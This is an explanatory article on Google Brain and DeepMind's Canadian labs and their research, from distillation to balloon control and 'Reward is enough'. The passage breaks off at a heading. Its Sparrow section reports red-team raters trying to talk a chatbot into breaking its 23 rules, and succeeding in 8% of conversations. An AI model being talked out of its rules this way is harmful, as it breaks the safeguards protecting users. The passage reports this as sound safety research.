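# The leaders of Google Brain's and DeepMind's Canadian labs in Toronto, Montreal and Edmonton

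## Toronto: Geoffrey Hinton's group at Google, 2013 to 2023

Between 2013 and 2017, Google and its subsidiary DeepMind set up artificial intelligence research groups in the Canadian cities of Toronto, Montreal and Edmonton, each built around academics who already worked there. The best known of these academics is Geoffrey Hinton, a University of Toronto computer scientist who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks.

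Google Brain was Google's own deep learning research division, based in Mountain View, California. DeepMind was a London company that Google bought in 2014 and ran separately. Each did its own hiring and had its own lab in Montreal until Google merged them into Google DeepMind in April 2023.

Toronto's strength was deep learning, which is machine learning with neural networks of many layers. A neural network is a program made of many simple connected units, and it learns by adjusting the strengths, or weights, of the connections. Nearly all deep learning relies on backpropagation, which measures the error at the network's output and works backwards through the layers to find how each weight should change. Edmonton's strength was reinforcement learning, a kind of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error to gain more of a numerical signal called reward.

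Canada had these researchers largely because it had funded them when few others would. Hinton left Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh for Toronto in 1987. According to *The AI superstars at Google, Facebook, Apple* (Onstad, 2018), he disliked American policy in Central America and the Defense Department's role in funding AI research. The Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), which backs unorthodox science, offered him a decent salary and the freedom to work on what he liked. He directed its programme on neural computation from 2004 to 2013, according to his University of Toronto biography.

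Once neural networks started to work, companies began hiring the students. The University of Toronto's *Vector Institute points to Toronto as the global hot spot for AI* reported in 2017 that virtually all of the university's new PhDs were leaving the country. That year the federal government responded with the C$125 million Pan-Canadian Artificial Intelligence Strategy. The Vector Institute in Toronto, Mila in Montreal and Amii in Edmonton shared the money. Google and DeepMind opened their four labs around the same time.

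| City | Parent | Leaders | Opened | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal | Google Brain | Hugo Larochelle | November 2016 | Joined Google DeepMind in April 2023 |
| Toronto | Google Brain | Geoffrey Hinton | 30 March 2017 | Joined Google DeepMind in April 2023 |
| Edmonton | DeepMind | Richard Sutton, Michael Bowling, Patrick Pilarski | July 2017 | DeepMind closed it in 2023 |
| Montreal | DeepMind | Doina Precup | October 2017 | Joined Google DeepMind in April 2023 |

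### The auction of DNNresearch

Hinton's route to Google began with an image-recognition contest. In 2012 his graduate students Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever built AlexNet, a deep network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Hinton told the story on *Machine Learning*, the computer scientist Tom Mitchell's podcast on the history of the field. The best rival systems had levelled off at an error rate of about 25%, counting an error whenever the right label was not among a system's five best guesses. AlexNet's error rate was 15% or 16%. Krizhevsky had trained it on two Nvidia graphics processors in his bedroom.

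Large companies then started asking to hire the three of them or fund a company. Hinton had no idea what the group was worth. Craig Boutilier, the chair of his department and an expert on auctions, pointed out that with many interested buyers and no known price, an auction was the obvious choice. So in 2012 the three formed DNNresearch, a company that existed only to be bought for its staff.

Google, Microsoft, DeepMind and the Chinese search company Baidu bid in a casino hotel at Lake Tahoe, and each raise had to be at least a million dollars. DeepMind, which was still independent, dropped out early. Hinton and his students stopped the auction at US$44 million, a price that Fortune (2024) also gives.

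Hinton told Mitchell that they had already passed the point where more money seemed useful and had begun to care more about where they would work. He could not fly at the time, which made a job with Baidu impractical. He had also spent the summer of 2012 at Google with Jeff Dean, the engineer who led Google Brain, and liked the group. *Geoffrey Hinton and Jeff Dean in Conversation*, Jacobs's summary of a 2025 event, reports that Hinton's position under Dean was described there as "64-year-old intern". The US$44 million is therefore the minimum that the market would have paid, and Baidu was apparently still bidding when Hinton ended the auction. This account is Hinton's own recollection, years later. *Google buys machine learning startup* (AFP, 2013) notes that Google disclosed no price when it announced the purchase.

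The terms let Hinton stay in Canada, while Krizhevsky and Sutskever moved to California. The University of Toronto's *U of T neural networks start-up acquired by Google* (2013) describes an arrangement in which he split his time between the university and Google's Toronto office and spent several months a year in Mountain View. His graduate students at the university kept their academic freedom, and Google had just given his research group US$600,000. He stayed at Google half-time for ten years.

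Google offered computing power as well as money. Peter Norvig, a research director at the company, told MIT Technology Review that it had invited Hinton to run models "100 times bigger than anyone else's". Google also came to own AlexNet's original code, and the Computer History Museum negotiated for five years to get it released, according to eWeek's *Revolutionary Code in AI History is Now Open Source*.

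### The 2017 launch

Google employed Hinton in Toronto for four years before it had a Google Brain lab there. Hinton (2017) announced the lab, Google Brain Toronto, in *Canada's AI Moment* on 30 March 2017, the day the Vector Institute launched. He did not name a director in the post. At the time, he was a vice-president and engineering fellow at Google and chief scientific adviser at Vector.

Vector is an independent non-profit institute that does research and trains graduate students for Canadian employers. According to Onstad, the federal and provincial governments put in more than C$100 million, and over 30 companies put in C$80 million. Google pledged C$5 million of that. It is odd that Google helped fund a remedy to a brain drain it had helped cause. But the lab and the institute shared the purpose of letting researchers take industry jobs without leaving Toronto, though a Google lab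 could do little to keep the profits in Canada as well.

### Distillation

Hinton's most widely used work at Google came out before the Toronto lab existed, and his co-authors were in Mountain View. *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) describes distillation, which trains a small network to imitate the output probabilities of a larger system. The most accurate system is often a single very large network or an ensemble, which averages the predictions of several networks, but both take too much computation to run for millions of users.

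Take a network that recognises handwritten digits. It gives each of the ten digits a score, called a logit, and converts the scores into probabilities:

qᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

Here zᵢ is the logit for digit i, qᵢ is its probability, and T is a "temperature", normally 1. A good network gives the right answer a probability close to 1, so the wrong answers get tiny probabilities. Most of what is worth copying is in those tiny probabilities. The paper's example is a handwritten 2 to which the network gives a one-in-a-million chance of being a 3 and a one-in-a-billion chance of being a 7. This means that this 2 looks more like a 3 than a 7, though another 2 might look more like a 7.

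Probabilities that close to zero would have almost no effect on a small network's training, so the temperature is raised. With T at 20, and only those three digits to choose from, the probabilities become about 0.54 for the 2, 0.27 for the 3 and 0.19 for the 7. The ranking is unchanged, but the probabilities for the 3 and the 7 are now large enough to learn from. The small network trains at the same high temperature to match these "soft targets", usually with a small weight on the true labels as well, and returns to a temperature of 1 when it is used.

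Hinton and his co-authors tested distillation on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits with 10,000 test images. Their large network had two hidden layers of 1,200 units. They trained it on images shifted by up to two pixels and used dropout, which switches off random units during training so that the network doesn't rely too heavily on any of them. It made 67 errors. A smaller network, with 800 units per layer and trained without shifted images or dropout, made 146. When the same small network was also trained to match the large network's soft targets at a temperature of 20, it made 74. Distillation had removed 72 of the 79 extra errors, even though the small network was not trained on shifted images.

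They then left every 3 out of the small network's training images. It made 206 errors, 133 of them on the 1,010 threes in the test set, mostly because it had learned a strong bias against answering "3". After the researchers corrected that one bias by hand, the network got 98.6% of the threes right. They chose the size of the correction using the test set itself, so the figure is somewhat inflated. The result is still striking, because the network had learned about threes only from the small probabilities of "3" that the large network gave to images of other digits.

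The gains were smaller on a speech model close to the one in Android voice search. Averaging ten models raised the share of correctly classified sound frames from 58.9% to 61.1%, and one distilled model reached 60.8%. The word error rate fell only from 10.9% to 10.7%. Soft targets helped far more when data were scarce. With 3% of the training data, a model trained on ordinary labels classified 44.5% of frames correctly, compared with 57.0% for one trained on soft targets.

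The basic idea was older: Rich Caruana and collaborators had compressed ensembles into single networks in 2006, as Hinton and his co-authors acknowledge. *Distilling Model Knowledge* (2015) credits Hinton's paper with the term "knowledge distillation" but lists several predecessors. The method became a routine way to turn large models, including the large language models behind chatbots, into smaller ones that take less computing to run.

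### SimCLR

Labeling images takes a lot of work because a person has to look at each one and say what is in it. *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations* (Chen, Kornblith and colleagues, 2020), with Hinton as the last author, introduced a method called SimCLR and showed how much a network could learn about images without labels.

It starts with a batch of N unlabelled images and makes two altered copies of each by cropping at random, distorting the colours and blurring. A large network turns every copy into a list of numbers, h, which is the representation the researchers are after. A small second network turns h into a shorter list, z. The task is then a matching game: given one copy, find the other copy of the same image among everything else in the batch. For a true pair i and j the training loss is

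loss(i, j) = −log [ exp(sim(zᵢ, zⱼ)/τ) / Σₖ exp(sim(zᵢ, zₖ)/τ) ]

where the sum runs over every copy k except i itself, "sim" is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, and τ is again a temperature. The loss falls as true pairs move together and all the other copies move away. After training, the researchers throw the small second network away and keep the large one.

Much of the paper is about why the details of the method matter. If cropping is the only alteration, the network can match two crops from one photograph by colour alone, because they tend to have the same mix of colours. Distorting the colours blocks that shortcut. In one set of runs, stronger distortion with some blur raised accuracy from 59.6% to 64.5%. The same change lowered accuracy from 77.0% to 75.4% for a network trained with labels, so copying what worked for ordinary training would not have produced SimCLR's recipe.

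Batch size also mattered. In a batch of 8,192 images, each true pair is compared with 16,382 incorrect matches, and Chen and colleagues used between 32 and 128 cores of Google's own AI chips to handle batches that large. Few university groups could have done this sort of work in 2020, but Norvig's offer had made it possible.

To test the result, they froze the network and trained only a linear classifier on top of it. It named 76.5% of ImageNet pictures correctly on the first guess, the same as ResNet-50, a standard network trained with every label. SimCLR needed a network four times as wide to match that score, which makes the result a bit less impressive, and it scored 69.3% at the standard width. The result with few labels is arguably better. With 1% of ImageNet's labels, SimCLR had the right answer among its top five guesses 85.8% of the time, beating AlexNet, which was trained with all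 of them.

Other methods soon overtook SimCLR. *A Survey on Self-Supervised Representation Learning* (2023) describes it alongside related methods such as Barlow Twins and VICReg, which don't use explicit wrong answers and so depend less on huge batches. The matching game outlasted SimCLR, and OpenAI used it in 2021 to train CLIP on photographs and their captions.

### Capsules, an idea that did not win

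Hinton had long thought that standard image networks need too many examples to learn that an object seen from a new angle is the same object. His alternative was the capsule, a small group of units whose joint output is a vector. The vector's length gives the probability that an object or part is present, and its direction encodes properties such as position, slant and thickness. In *Dynamic Routing Between Capsules* (2017), Sabour, Frosst and Hinton had each capsule predict the outputs of the capsules in the layer above, then strengthened its links to those whose outputs matched its predictions. For example, if the capsules for a nose and a mouth predicted the same face in the same pose, they would together activate the "face" capsule.

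The capsule network worked very well on digits. It got 0.25% of MNIST wrong, against 0.39% for a conventional network with over four times as many weights. On pairs of digits printed almost on top of each other, its error rate was 5.2%, against 8.1% for a conventional network. It did less well on small colour photographs. Seven capsule networks voting together had a 10.6% error rate on CIFAR-10, a standard set of such photographs, which was about the same as conventional networks when they were first tried on it. Sabour and colleagues thought this was because a capsule network does better when it can account for everything in the picture, and real backgrounds vary too much for that.

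The press and some researchers were thrilled anyway; Onstad called the reception giddy. But according to the paper, capsules probably needed "a lot more small insights" before they could beat a mature technology. Those insights did not come, or came too slowly. Researchers were still refining capsules years later, for instance in *Hierarchical Object-Centric Learning with Capsule Networks* (2024), but conventional networks, and later transformers, the design behind large language models, dominated the field.

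### The Forward-Forward algorithm

Hinton's last large project at Google was an attempt to train neural networks without backpropagation, the method he had helped to make famous. Backpropagation sends error signals backwards through the same connections that carried the data forwards, and he doubted that a brain could do this. It also requires an exact model of what the hardware computed on the way forward, which rules out some cheap, low-power analogue chips. He published the work in December 2022 as *The Forward-Forward Algorithm: Some Preliminary Investigations*.

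The algorithm replaces the forward and backward passes with two forward passes, one on real data and one on bad data. With digits, Hinton wrote a label into the corner of each image. An image with its correct label is a positive example, and an image with a wrong label is a negative one. Every layer has its own score, called goodness, which is the sum of the squares of its units' activities. The layer changes its weights to push goodness above a threshold θ for positive examples and below it for negative ones. In symbols, the layer's estimate that an example is positive is

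p(positive) = σ( Σⱼ yⱼ² − θ )

where yⱼ is the activity of unit j and σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Before passing its activities on, the layer rescales them to a standard length. Otherwise the next layer could simply read off the goodness and learn nothing new. To classify a fresh image, one tries all ten labels and picks the one with the highest goodness.

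No error signal passes between layers. *Energy-Efficient Supervised Learning with a Binary Stochastic Forward-Forward Algorithm* (2025) explains that the procedure in effect trains a series of shallow networks, one on top of the next, whereas backpropagation trains a single deep one. This is the procedure's attraction and probably also its weakness, since an early layer receives no information about what later layers need from it.

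A network with four hidden layers of 2,000 units, trained with Hinton's forward-forward algorithm, reached a 1.36% error rate on MNIST after 60 passes through the training data. Backpropagation takes about 20 passes to do similarly well. On CIFAR-10, the best forward-forward network with two hidden layers had a 41% error rate, compared with 37% for backpropagation. Hinton did not expect the algorithm to replace backpropagation where power is plentiful.

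Follow-up work has been steady and small in scale. *Extending the Forward Forward Algorithm* (2023) got results comparable to backpropagation on data other than images, and found that the best threshold depends on the depth and size of the layers. *The Trifecta* (2023) proposed three techniques for training deeper Forward-Forward networks and left several questions open. *The Forward-Forward Algorithm* (2025), which has the same main title as Hinton's paper, studied what happens inside these networks as they train, which was still unclear. No leading AI company is known to train its large models with Forward-Forward.

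The project may have mattered more for how it changed Hinton's opinions. Toronto Life's *Rage Against the Machine*, a 2023 profile, describes his attempt to build a more brain-like AI that used less energy, but doesn't name the algorithm. The more the system resembled the brain, the worse it performed, and he concluded that digital intelligence might be the better kind. That conclusion contributed to his resignation from Google in 2023.

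### The people, and who is there now

Several of Hinton's collaborators at Google later started companies. Sutskever left to co-found OpenAI in 2015. Nicholas Frosst, who worked on capsules at Google Brain Toronto, co-founded Cohere, a Toronto company that builds language models for businesses, in 2019 with Aidan Gomez and Ivan Zhang. Mohammad Norouzi, who co-wrote the SimCLR paper, founded the image-generation company Ideogram in Toronto in 2022 with William Chan, Chitwan Saharia and Jonathan Ho, also from Google Brain. Two of the three companies are in Toronto, a fair result for a city worried about losing its graduates, though OpenAI, by far the largest, is in San Francisco.

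DeepMind came late to Toronto. In the early 2020s, while its Edmonton office was still open, it advertised for a research scientist in Toronto and confirmed that it planned a small team there, according to a CNBC report carried by NBC Washington. One DeepMind employee was already working out of Google's Toronto office. LinkedIn then listed 51 DeepMind staff in Canada, out of about 1,000 worldwide. The 2023 merger put that small team and the much better known Google Brain group into one organisation. No good public source names anyone as head of Google DeepMind's Toronto research since Hinton left.

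## Montreal: two labs under Hugo Larochelle and Doina Precup

Google ended up with two labs in Montreal because Google Brain and DeepMind hired separately, and the city had researchers to suit both. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, taught at the Université de Montréal. Doina Precup taught at McGill University and worked on reinforcement learning, one of DeepMind's specialities. Both belonged to Mila, the institute Bengio had founded in 1993. By late 2016 the two universities had more than 150 deep learning researchers, including students, a group Mila described as the greatest academic concentration in the world.

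Google announced the first of the two labs in November 2016, a Google Brain research group in its Montreal office led by Hugo Larochelle. He had done his doctorate with Bengio and a postdoctoral fellowship with Hinton, then co-founded Whetlab, a machine learning startup that Twitter bought in 2015. Google also gave C$4.5 million over three years to Bengio and seven other Mila professors, including Precup, who was running DeepMind's Montreal lab less than a year later.

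Shibl Mourad, who ran Google's Montreal site, was eager to persuade DeepMind to open a lab in the city and helped to bring that about. Mourad (2022) recalls in *How the DeepMind Montreal Team is Contributing to Solving Intelligence* that he left his first meeting so inspired that he decided to join DeepMind himself. The fact that a Google manager had to make the case suggests how separate the two companies were.

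DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis announced the lab on 6 October 2017 in *Strengthening our commitment to Canadian research* (Hassabis, 2017). He wrote that Precup would keep her McGill professorship and go on teaching, while Mourad headed engineering and programme management in both Montreal and Edmonton. DeepMind also intended to fund research and PhD students at McGill and promised to publish its own papers openly.

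### Steering balloons with reinforcement learning

The best-known project of Larochelle's lab was a controller for balloons. Loon, a company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, flew balloons in the stratosphere to provide internet access on the ground. A Loon balloon can only rise or sink, by pumping air in or out. Winds blow in different directions at different heights, so the balloon steers by moving to a height where the wind is useful. *The Balloon Learning Environment* (Greaves and Castro, 2022) describes the aim as keeping the balloon within 50 km of a fixed ground station for as much time as possible.

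The balloon measures the wind only where it is and relies on forecasts for every other height. Good winds rarely last. The pump runs on solar power by day and batteries by night, so a balloon that manoeuvres too much in the evening can barely steer before dawn. Sometimes no available wind blows towards the station, and the balloon has to zigzag like a sailing boat.

Marc Bellemare led reinforcement learning research at Google's Montreal lab. In *Nature* in 2020, he and colleagues at the lab and at Loon described a replacement for StationSeeker, a conventional controller that Loon's engineers had spent years tuning. The new controller had learned to steer in simulation. According to Candido's *Drifting Efficiently Through the Stratosphere Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), they trained it on tens of millions of hours of simulated flight.

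The balloon team used a variant of Q-learning. Ordinary Q-learning estimates Q(s, a), the average total reward an agent can expect if it takes action a in situation s, and picks the action with the highest estimate. The team's variant, distributional Q-learning, estimates how likely each possible total is. For example, one climb might always work moderately well, while another usually works brilliantly but sometimes strands the balloon. The two climbs could have the same average reward despite their different distributions. Bellemare had developed the technique with Will Dabney and Rémi Munos at DeepMind, so Google Brain and DeepMind were sharing ideas and people well before they merged.

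In July 2019 the team flew one balloon with a learned controller over Peru, near another that used StationSeeker. The learned controller kept its balloon closer to the target throughout. One flight could have been luck, so the team ran a longer test over the equatorial Pacific, at a spot where StationSeeker already performed very well. Over 39 days and nearly 3,000 flight hours, the learned controller kept balloons in range more often and used less power. StationSeeker tended to head straight for the centre, overshoot and turn back, while the learned controller let its balloons drift near the edge of the permitted area. The power it saved could go to the communications equipment.

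Loon then put the controller into normal service. Candido, Loon's chief technology officer, who had helped build the system that lost, believed this was the first use of reinforcement learning in a production aerospace system. Loon shut down in 2021. In 2022, Google released a simulator based on the problem so other researchers could test their own controllers.

### Why a handful of runs misleads

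Luck is a problem throughout reinforcement learning. A network starts with random weights and its agent explores partly at random, so training the same algorithm twice can produce quite different scores. Five training runs on each of more than 50 Atari video games, a standard test, took over 1,000 days of computing on a graphics processor. Most researchers therefore made three to ten runs and published a single average or median, often with no margin of error.

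In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021), Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues from Google Brain and Mila, including Bellemare, measured how misleading results from a few training runs could be. They trained five well-known algorithms 100 times each on a test that allows only two to three hours of play on each of 26 Atari games. They then repeatedly drew small samples from those runs to see what a researcher with only a few runs might have reported.

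The medians varied enough to reverse published rankings. One algorithm, DER, was probably better than another, OTR, although OTR had the higher published score. A third, CURL, had appeared to beat DER because its developers reported its best score during training instead of its final score. When DER was scored the same way, it did much better than CURL. A reliable median needed about 50 to 100 runs, not the 20 or 30 that researchers commonly assumed were enough, and few had the computing power for that many.

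Agarwal and colleagues' remedy was to get more information out of the runs that researchers could afford. They recommended three changes:

- **Report a range.** Draw runs at random from the existing ones, with repeats allowed, and recalculate the overall score. After many repetitions, the middle 95% of the results gives a confidence interval.
- **Show all the scores.** For M games and N runs per game, plot the fraction of runs that score above each threshold τ:

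F(τ) = (1/MN) Σₘ Σₙ 1[xₘₙ > τ]

Here xₘₙ is the score of run n on game m, and the bracket is 1 when that score is above τ and 0 otherwise.

- **Use the interquartile mean.** Throw away the lowest and highest quarters of the runs and average the rest.

An invented example shows why the last change helps. It uses eight scores on the usual scale, where 0 is random play and 1 is an average human: 0, 0, 0.2, 0.5, 0.6, 1.1, 1.2 and 50. The mean is 6.7, almost entirely because of the 50. (Two real algorithms scored above 50 on the game *James Bond*.) The median is 0.55 and the interquartile mean is 0.6. If the 0.2 fell to 0, the median would stay the same, but the interquartile mean would drop to 0.55.

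When evaluated with these tools, many reported advances looked doubtful. On a set of simulated control tasks, most algorithms did not consistently outrank the ones they were supposed to have improved on. Bellemare's own distributional algorithm from 2017, C51, had a reputation for being much better than the older DQN, but its range of scores overlapped heavily with that of a version of DQN trained with a newer procedure.

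This is probably the most useful thing the lab produced, because it applies to everyone's results. The paper won an outstanding paper award, and its authors released free software for the calculations. They worried about incentives, since careful statistics usually lead to more modest claims. The problem persists, and *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) returns to it and cites the 2021 paper.

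### Options

Precup's best-known idea dates from 1999, before DeepMind existed. She, Richard Sutton and Satinder Singh wanted reinforcement learning agents to plan at more than one time scale. A person going to the airport plans in steps such as calling a taxi, but a basic reinforcement learning agent can choose only among actions as small as moving a finger.

Imagine a delivery robot that moves one metre at a time in any of four directions, and suppose the lift is 40 moves from its desk. There are over a million billion billion possible sequences of 40 moves. An option packages many moves into one choice, such as "go to the door". It has three parts:

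- the situations in which it can start (anywhere in the room);
- a policy, which is a rule for choosing each move (step towards the door);
- a stopping rule, which gives the probability of ending in each situation (1 at the doorway, 0 elsewhere in the room).

The robot can then learn about options much as it would learn about single moves. If it starts option o in situation s and the option ends k steps later in situation s′, the update is

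Q(s, o) ← Q(s, o) + α [ r₁ + γr₂ + … + γᵏ⁻¹rₖ + γᵏ maxₒ′ Q(s′, o′) − Q(s, o) ]

The r terms are the rewards collected along the way. The discount γ, a number just below 1, makes later rewards count for less, and α sets how far each experience shifts the estimate. When k is 1, this is ordinary Q-learning. In its simplest form, Q-learning spreads the value of reaching the lift back by one move per trip, so it takes about 40 trips to affect the estimate at the desk. If three options cover the route, it takes about three trips.

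But somebody has to provide the options, and badly chosen ones can waste the agent's time. A lot of later research has tried to get agents to find their own. On her website, Precup says she is especially interested in agents that learn the right level of abstraction for themselves. Her later work includes Skipper, a planning system that automatically divides a task into subtasks. It handled unfamiliar situations better than some earlier planners of this kind.

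### Sparrow and the survey of harms

DeepMind Montreal contributed to over 45 papers in its first five years, by Mourad's count. They covered topics from kidney injury prediction to theorem proving, and included "Reward is Enough", which Precup wrote with Sutton and others. Mourad's list of collaborations also includes two well-known works on language model safety.

One is Sparrow, a chatbot that DeepMind built for research in 2022. In *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022) started with a large language model and wrote 23 rules for it, such as "Do not make statements which are threatening." Human raters then chose the best of several replies. In a separate task, they saw a single rule, tried to talk Sparrow into breaking it, and judged whether they had succeeded.

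The researchers trained one set of models to predict which reply people would prefer and another to predict whether a reply broke a rule. They then used reinforcement learning to train Sparrow to do well on both. Asking raters about one rule at a time was clearer than asking whether a reply was "safe", and it let the researchers see exactly what had gone wrong. Sparrow could also search Google and show its evidence. When it did so for factual questions, raters found the answer plausible and supported 78% of the time.

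People trying to make Sparrow break a rule succeeded in 8% of conversations. That rate was much lower than for the simpler chatbots DeepMind compared it with, but it would be high for a product with millions of users. The figure covers only the 23 rules, which Glaese and colleagues did not consider complete, and raters sometimes disagreed about whether Sparrow had broken one. The training could even make some social biases worse, because it corrected individual replies and could miss a pattern of unfairness across many of them.

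In the other work, *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (2021), Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues list 21 risks in six areas: discrimination and toxic language, leaks of private information, misinformation, malicious use, harms from human-like chatbots, and wider effects on jobs and the environment. They mark each risk as observed or anticipated and try to trace it to its origin. For instance, a model that reveals someone's private data may have been trained on that data, so removing it from the training set is one possible remedy.

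The survey came out a year before ChatGPT, and much of its list has held up well. Its biggest gap is that Weidinger and colleagues deliberately left out risks that depended on capabilities several years away, including superintelligence.

Montreal probably did a minor part of this work. Neither Precup nor Mourad is an author of either paper, and Mourad claims only that the Montreal team "collaborated on" them. Both papers list DeepMind as the employer without naming a city, but the company had its headquarters and most of its staff in London. Precup has a more direct claim to the options work than to Sparrow.

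### The merger and the retreat from publishing

After the April 2023 merger combined the two Montreal labs, Larochelle continued to lead research there. The merged company's main task was to build Gemini, Google's competitor to ChatGPT, and Sifted reported doubts about the future of researchers whose work was less closely tied to products.

Publishing had already become contentious across the industry. Google researchers had published the transformer design in 2017, and OpenAI used it to build the models behind ChatGPT. This gave companies a reason to keep new ideas secret. Richard Socher, who runs the AI company You.com, told Hemmadi (2024) in *Publish or profit* that before ChatGPT "everyone was publishing, in all the major labs, all the time".

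In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its researchers to publish. The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025) says the newspaper's sources were seven current and former DeepMind scientists, who described stricter vetting and more bureaucracy. According to ITdaily's *Gemini Above All*, management delayed some papers by up to six months and blocked others, including papers with sensitive details about Gemini or comparisons that made it look bad.

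There can be good safety reasons to keep AI research private, but hiding an unflattering comparison is not one of them. Google (2025) said in its February report on responsible AI that it remained "committed to sharing what we learn". That promise is much vaguer than the one Hassabis made to Montreal in 2017, and Google could keep it while blocking any particular paper.

Larochelle left Google in 2025. He told Hemmadi (2025), in *Mila's Hugo Larochelle says academia can do what industry won't*, that the company had grown more resistant to publishing and to working with academics. This "misalignment" with his interest in open science was part of the reason he left, though he thought the change was an understandable result of commercial competition. He had also been at Google for nearly ten years, and his old supervisor's job had become available.

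Precup stayed, and as of November 2026 she still heads Google DeepMind's Montreal office and is still a McGill professor, according to Mila's page *Doina Precup*. The papers listed there show her continuing interest in reinforcement learning. One, on continual learning, splits an agent's estimates of future reward into a permanent part that changes slowly and a temporary part that adapts quickly to new situations. Another uses reinforcement learning to search for molecules that could become drugs.

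### Larochelle at Mila

Larochelle became Mila's scientific director on 2 September 2025. Laurent Charlin, another of the professors on Google's 2016 grant list, had filled in after Bengio moved to an advisory role. Larochelle chairs the scientific council and sets the direction of research (Mila, 2025). In an interview for BetaKit's *New era at Mila as Hugo Larochelle named scientific director*, he said he also wanted to help professors and students start companies. He called himself "vigilant" about some aspects of AI but thought businesses were ready to adopt it widely.

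He plans to compete with much richer companies mostly by working on different things. He told Hemmadi that academics could work on problems that get less attention from industry, such as training models with far less energy or building systems that learn continually. He also encourages what he calls "AI and x", in which AI researchers team up with specialists in another field. In one such project, he and the ecologist Etienne Laliberté use drone footage to count and identify the trees in a forest, which could help check whether carbon-offset projects have planted the trees they promised.

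Mila's *Hugo Larochelle* gives an idea of his recent research. Birdsong, which his teams studied at Google, is still there: one paper describes an algorithm that divides recordings into syllables without any human labels and can tell individual birds apart. Another project, BRIDGE, estimates how long a task would take a person from how well AI models do on it. It uses a formula from the theory of exams:

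P(model solves task) = σ( a(θ − b) )

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the task's difficulty, a is how sharply the task separates strong models from weak ones, and σ again maps the result to the range from 0 to 1. Difficulty rose linearly with the logarithm of the time people needed. From this, the researchers estimated that the length of task a leading model can complete with a 50% success rate doubles about every six months. The research organisation METR had found similar exponential growth using a different method.

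Mila has kept growing and now has nearly 2,000 researchers and professionals. In October 2026, Mila (2026) announced closer cooperation with Inria, France's national institute for digital science. Mila researchers also had more than 90 papers accepted that year at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. It is too early to say how much of this is due to Larochelle.

He also still works in industry, as scientific lead at Adaption Labs, a startup that Sara Hooker, formerly of Google DeepMind and Cohere, founded with Sudip Roy. It raised US$50 million in February 2026 (Kahn, 2026, *Former Cohere exec Sara Hooker has raised $50 million*) and is betting on smaller models that need less computing power.

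## Edmonton: DeepMind Alberta under Sutton, Bowling and Pilarski

DeepMind opened its first research office outside the United Kingdom in Edmonton in July 2017, three months before its Montreal lab. The company had been hiring researchers from the University of Alberta for years.

Richard Sutton, who had co-written the standard textbook on reinforcement learning, came to the university from AT&T in 2003. In the Sequoia Capital podcast episode *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he recalls that he was dying of cancer at the time and took the job during a remission. Few AI researchers then took reinforcement learning seriously. Marc Bellemare, who later worked on the Montreal balloons, started a doctorate in Edmonton in 2007. He told Hemmadi (2025), in *What rose from the ashes of DeepMind Alberta*, that people knew the field as "the discipline that doesn't work".

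DeepMind took reinforcement learning seriously from the start, and Sutton became the company's first adviser in 2010. David Silver, whose doctorate Sutton supervised, had worked on Go programs in Edmonton. He went on to lead reinforcement learning at DeepMind, whose AlphaGo program beat the champion Lee Sedol in March 2016. Vlad Mnih, who took a master's degree in Alberta before studying under Hinton in Toronto, led the team that taught a neural network to play Atari games from screen images. By 2017, DeepMind had hired nearly a dozen Alberta graduates and was helping to fund PhDs at the university.

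Sutton ran the new office with Michael Bowling and Patrick Pilarski, and all three kept their professorships. The other founding members were Adam White and six researchers who had worked on DeepStack, a poker program from Bowling's university group that played Texas hold 'em better than most professionals. The office grew from these 10 people to 27.

Sutton's groups worked on the foundations of reinforcement learning, especially continual learning, in which a system keeps learning for as long as it is in use. Bowling's worked on programs that could master more kinds of games. One of them, Player of Games (2021), could play chess and Go, where both players see the whole board, as well as poker, where players can't see each other's cards. Pilarski developed robotic prosthetic limbs that learn to predict the movements their users want. Projects that needed enormous computing power stayed in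 London. Brian Tanner, an engineer at the Edmonton office, described it to Hemmadi as "a very ideas-driven team".

### "Reward is enough"

The boldest of those ideas appeared in "Reward is enough", a 2021 paper by Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Sutton. They proposed that intelligence and all its abilities, including perception, language and social skill, can be understood as ways of getting more reward. A squirrel, for example, needs to see, remember and plan to survive. On this view, nobody has to design those abilities separately, because a good enough learner would develop them while pursuing a single goal.

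A reviewer in TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021) called the claim "so vague as to be almost meaningless" and complained that it lacked specific evidence. Sutton narrowed it somewhat in AIhub's *What is AI?* (2021), saying that reward is enough to specify the problem but does not supply the solution. He also defined intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals, so that anything good at maximising reward is intelligent "almost by definition". The narrower claim is easier to defend but less informative, since it no longer gives an engineer a way to build anything.

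The main objection is that the reward is a single number. Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, point out that animals and people have many conflicting goals. Pain needs an immediate response, for example, while hunger can wait for hours. Silver and his co-authors had already argued that one number can be a weighted combination of several objectives, but no weighting can produce some sensible compromises.

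Suppose a taxi company rates three driving styles for speed and safety. One scores 10 for speed and 0 for safety, another scores 0 and 10, and a compromise scores 4 and 4. If speed has weight w and safety has weight 1 − w, the two extreme styles total 10w and 10(1 − w), and at least one of those is always 5 or more. The compromise always totals 4, so it never wins. The company could fix this by rewarding the lower of the two ratings, which makes the example more a problem for weighted sums than for single numbers. But if safety has strict priority, so that no gain in speed can make up for any loss of safety, a single number generally can't represent the company's preferences.

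Vamplew and colleagues accept that a single reward could produce some abilities, such as imitation. They would still give an agent a separate reward for each objective, partly so it could adapt quickly when priorities changed. They also think a very capable AI pursuing a single reward would be too likely to behave unsafely.

### When a goal can be expressed as reward

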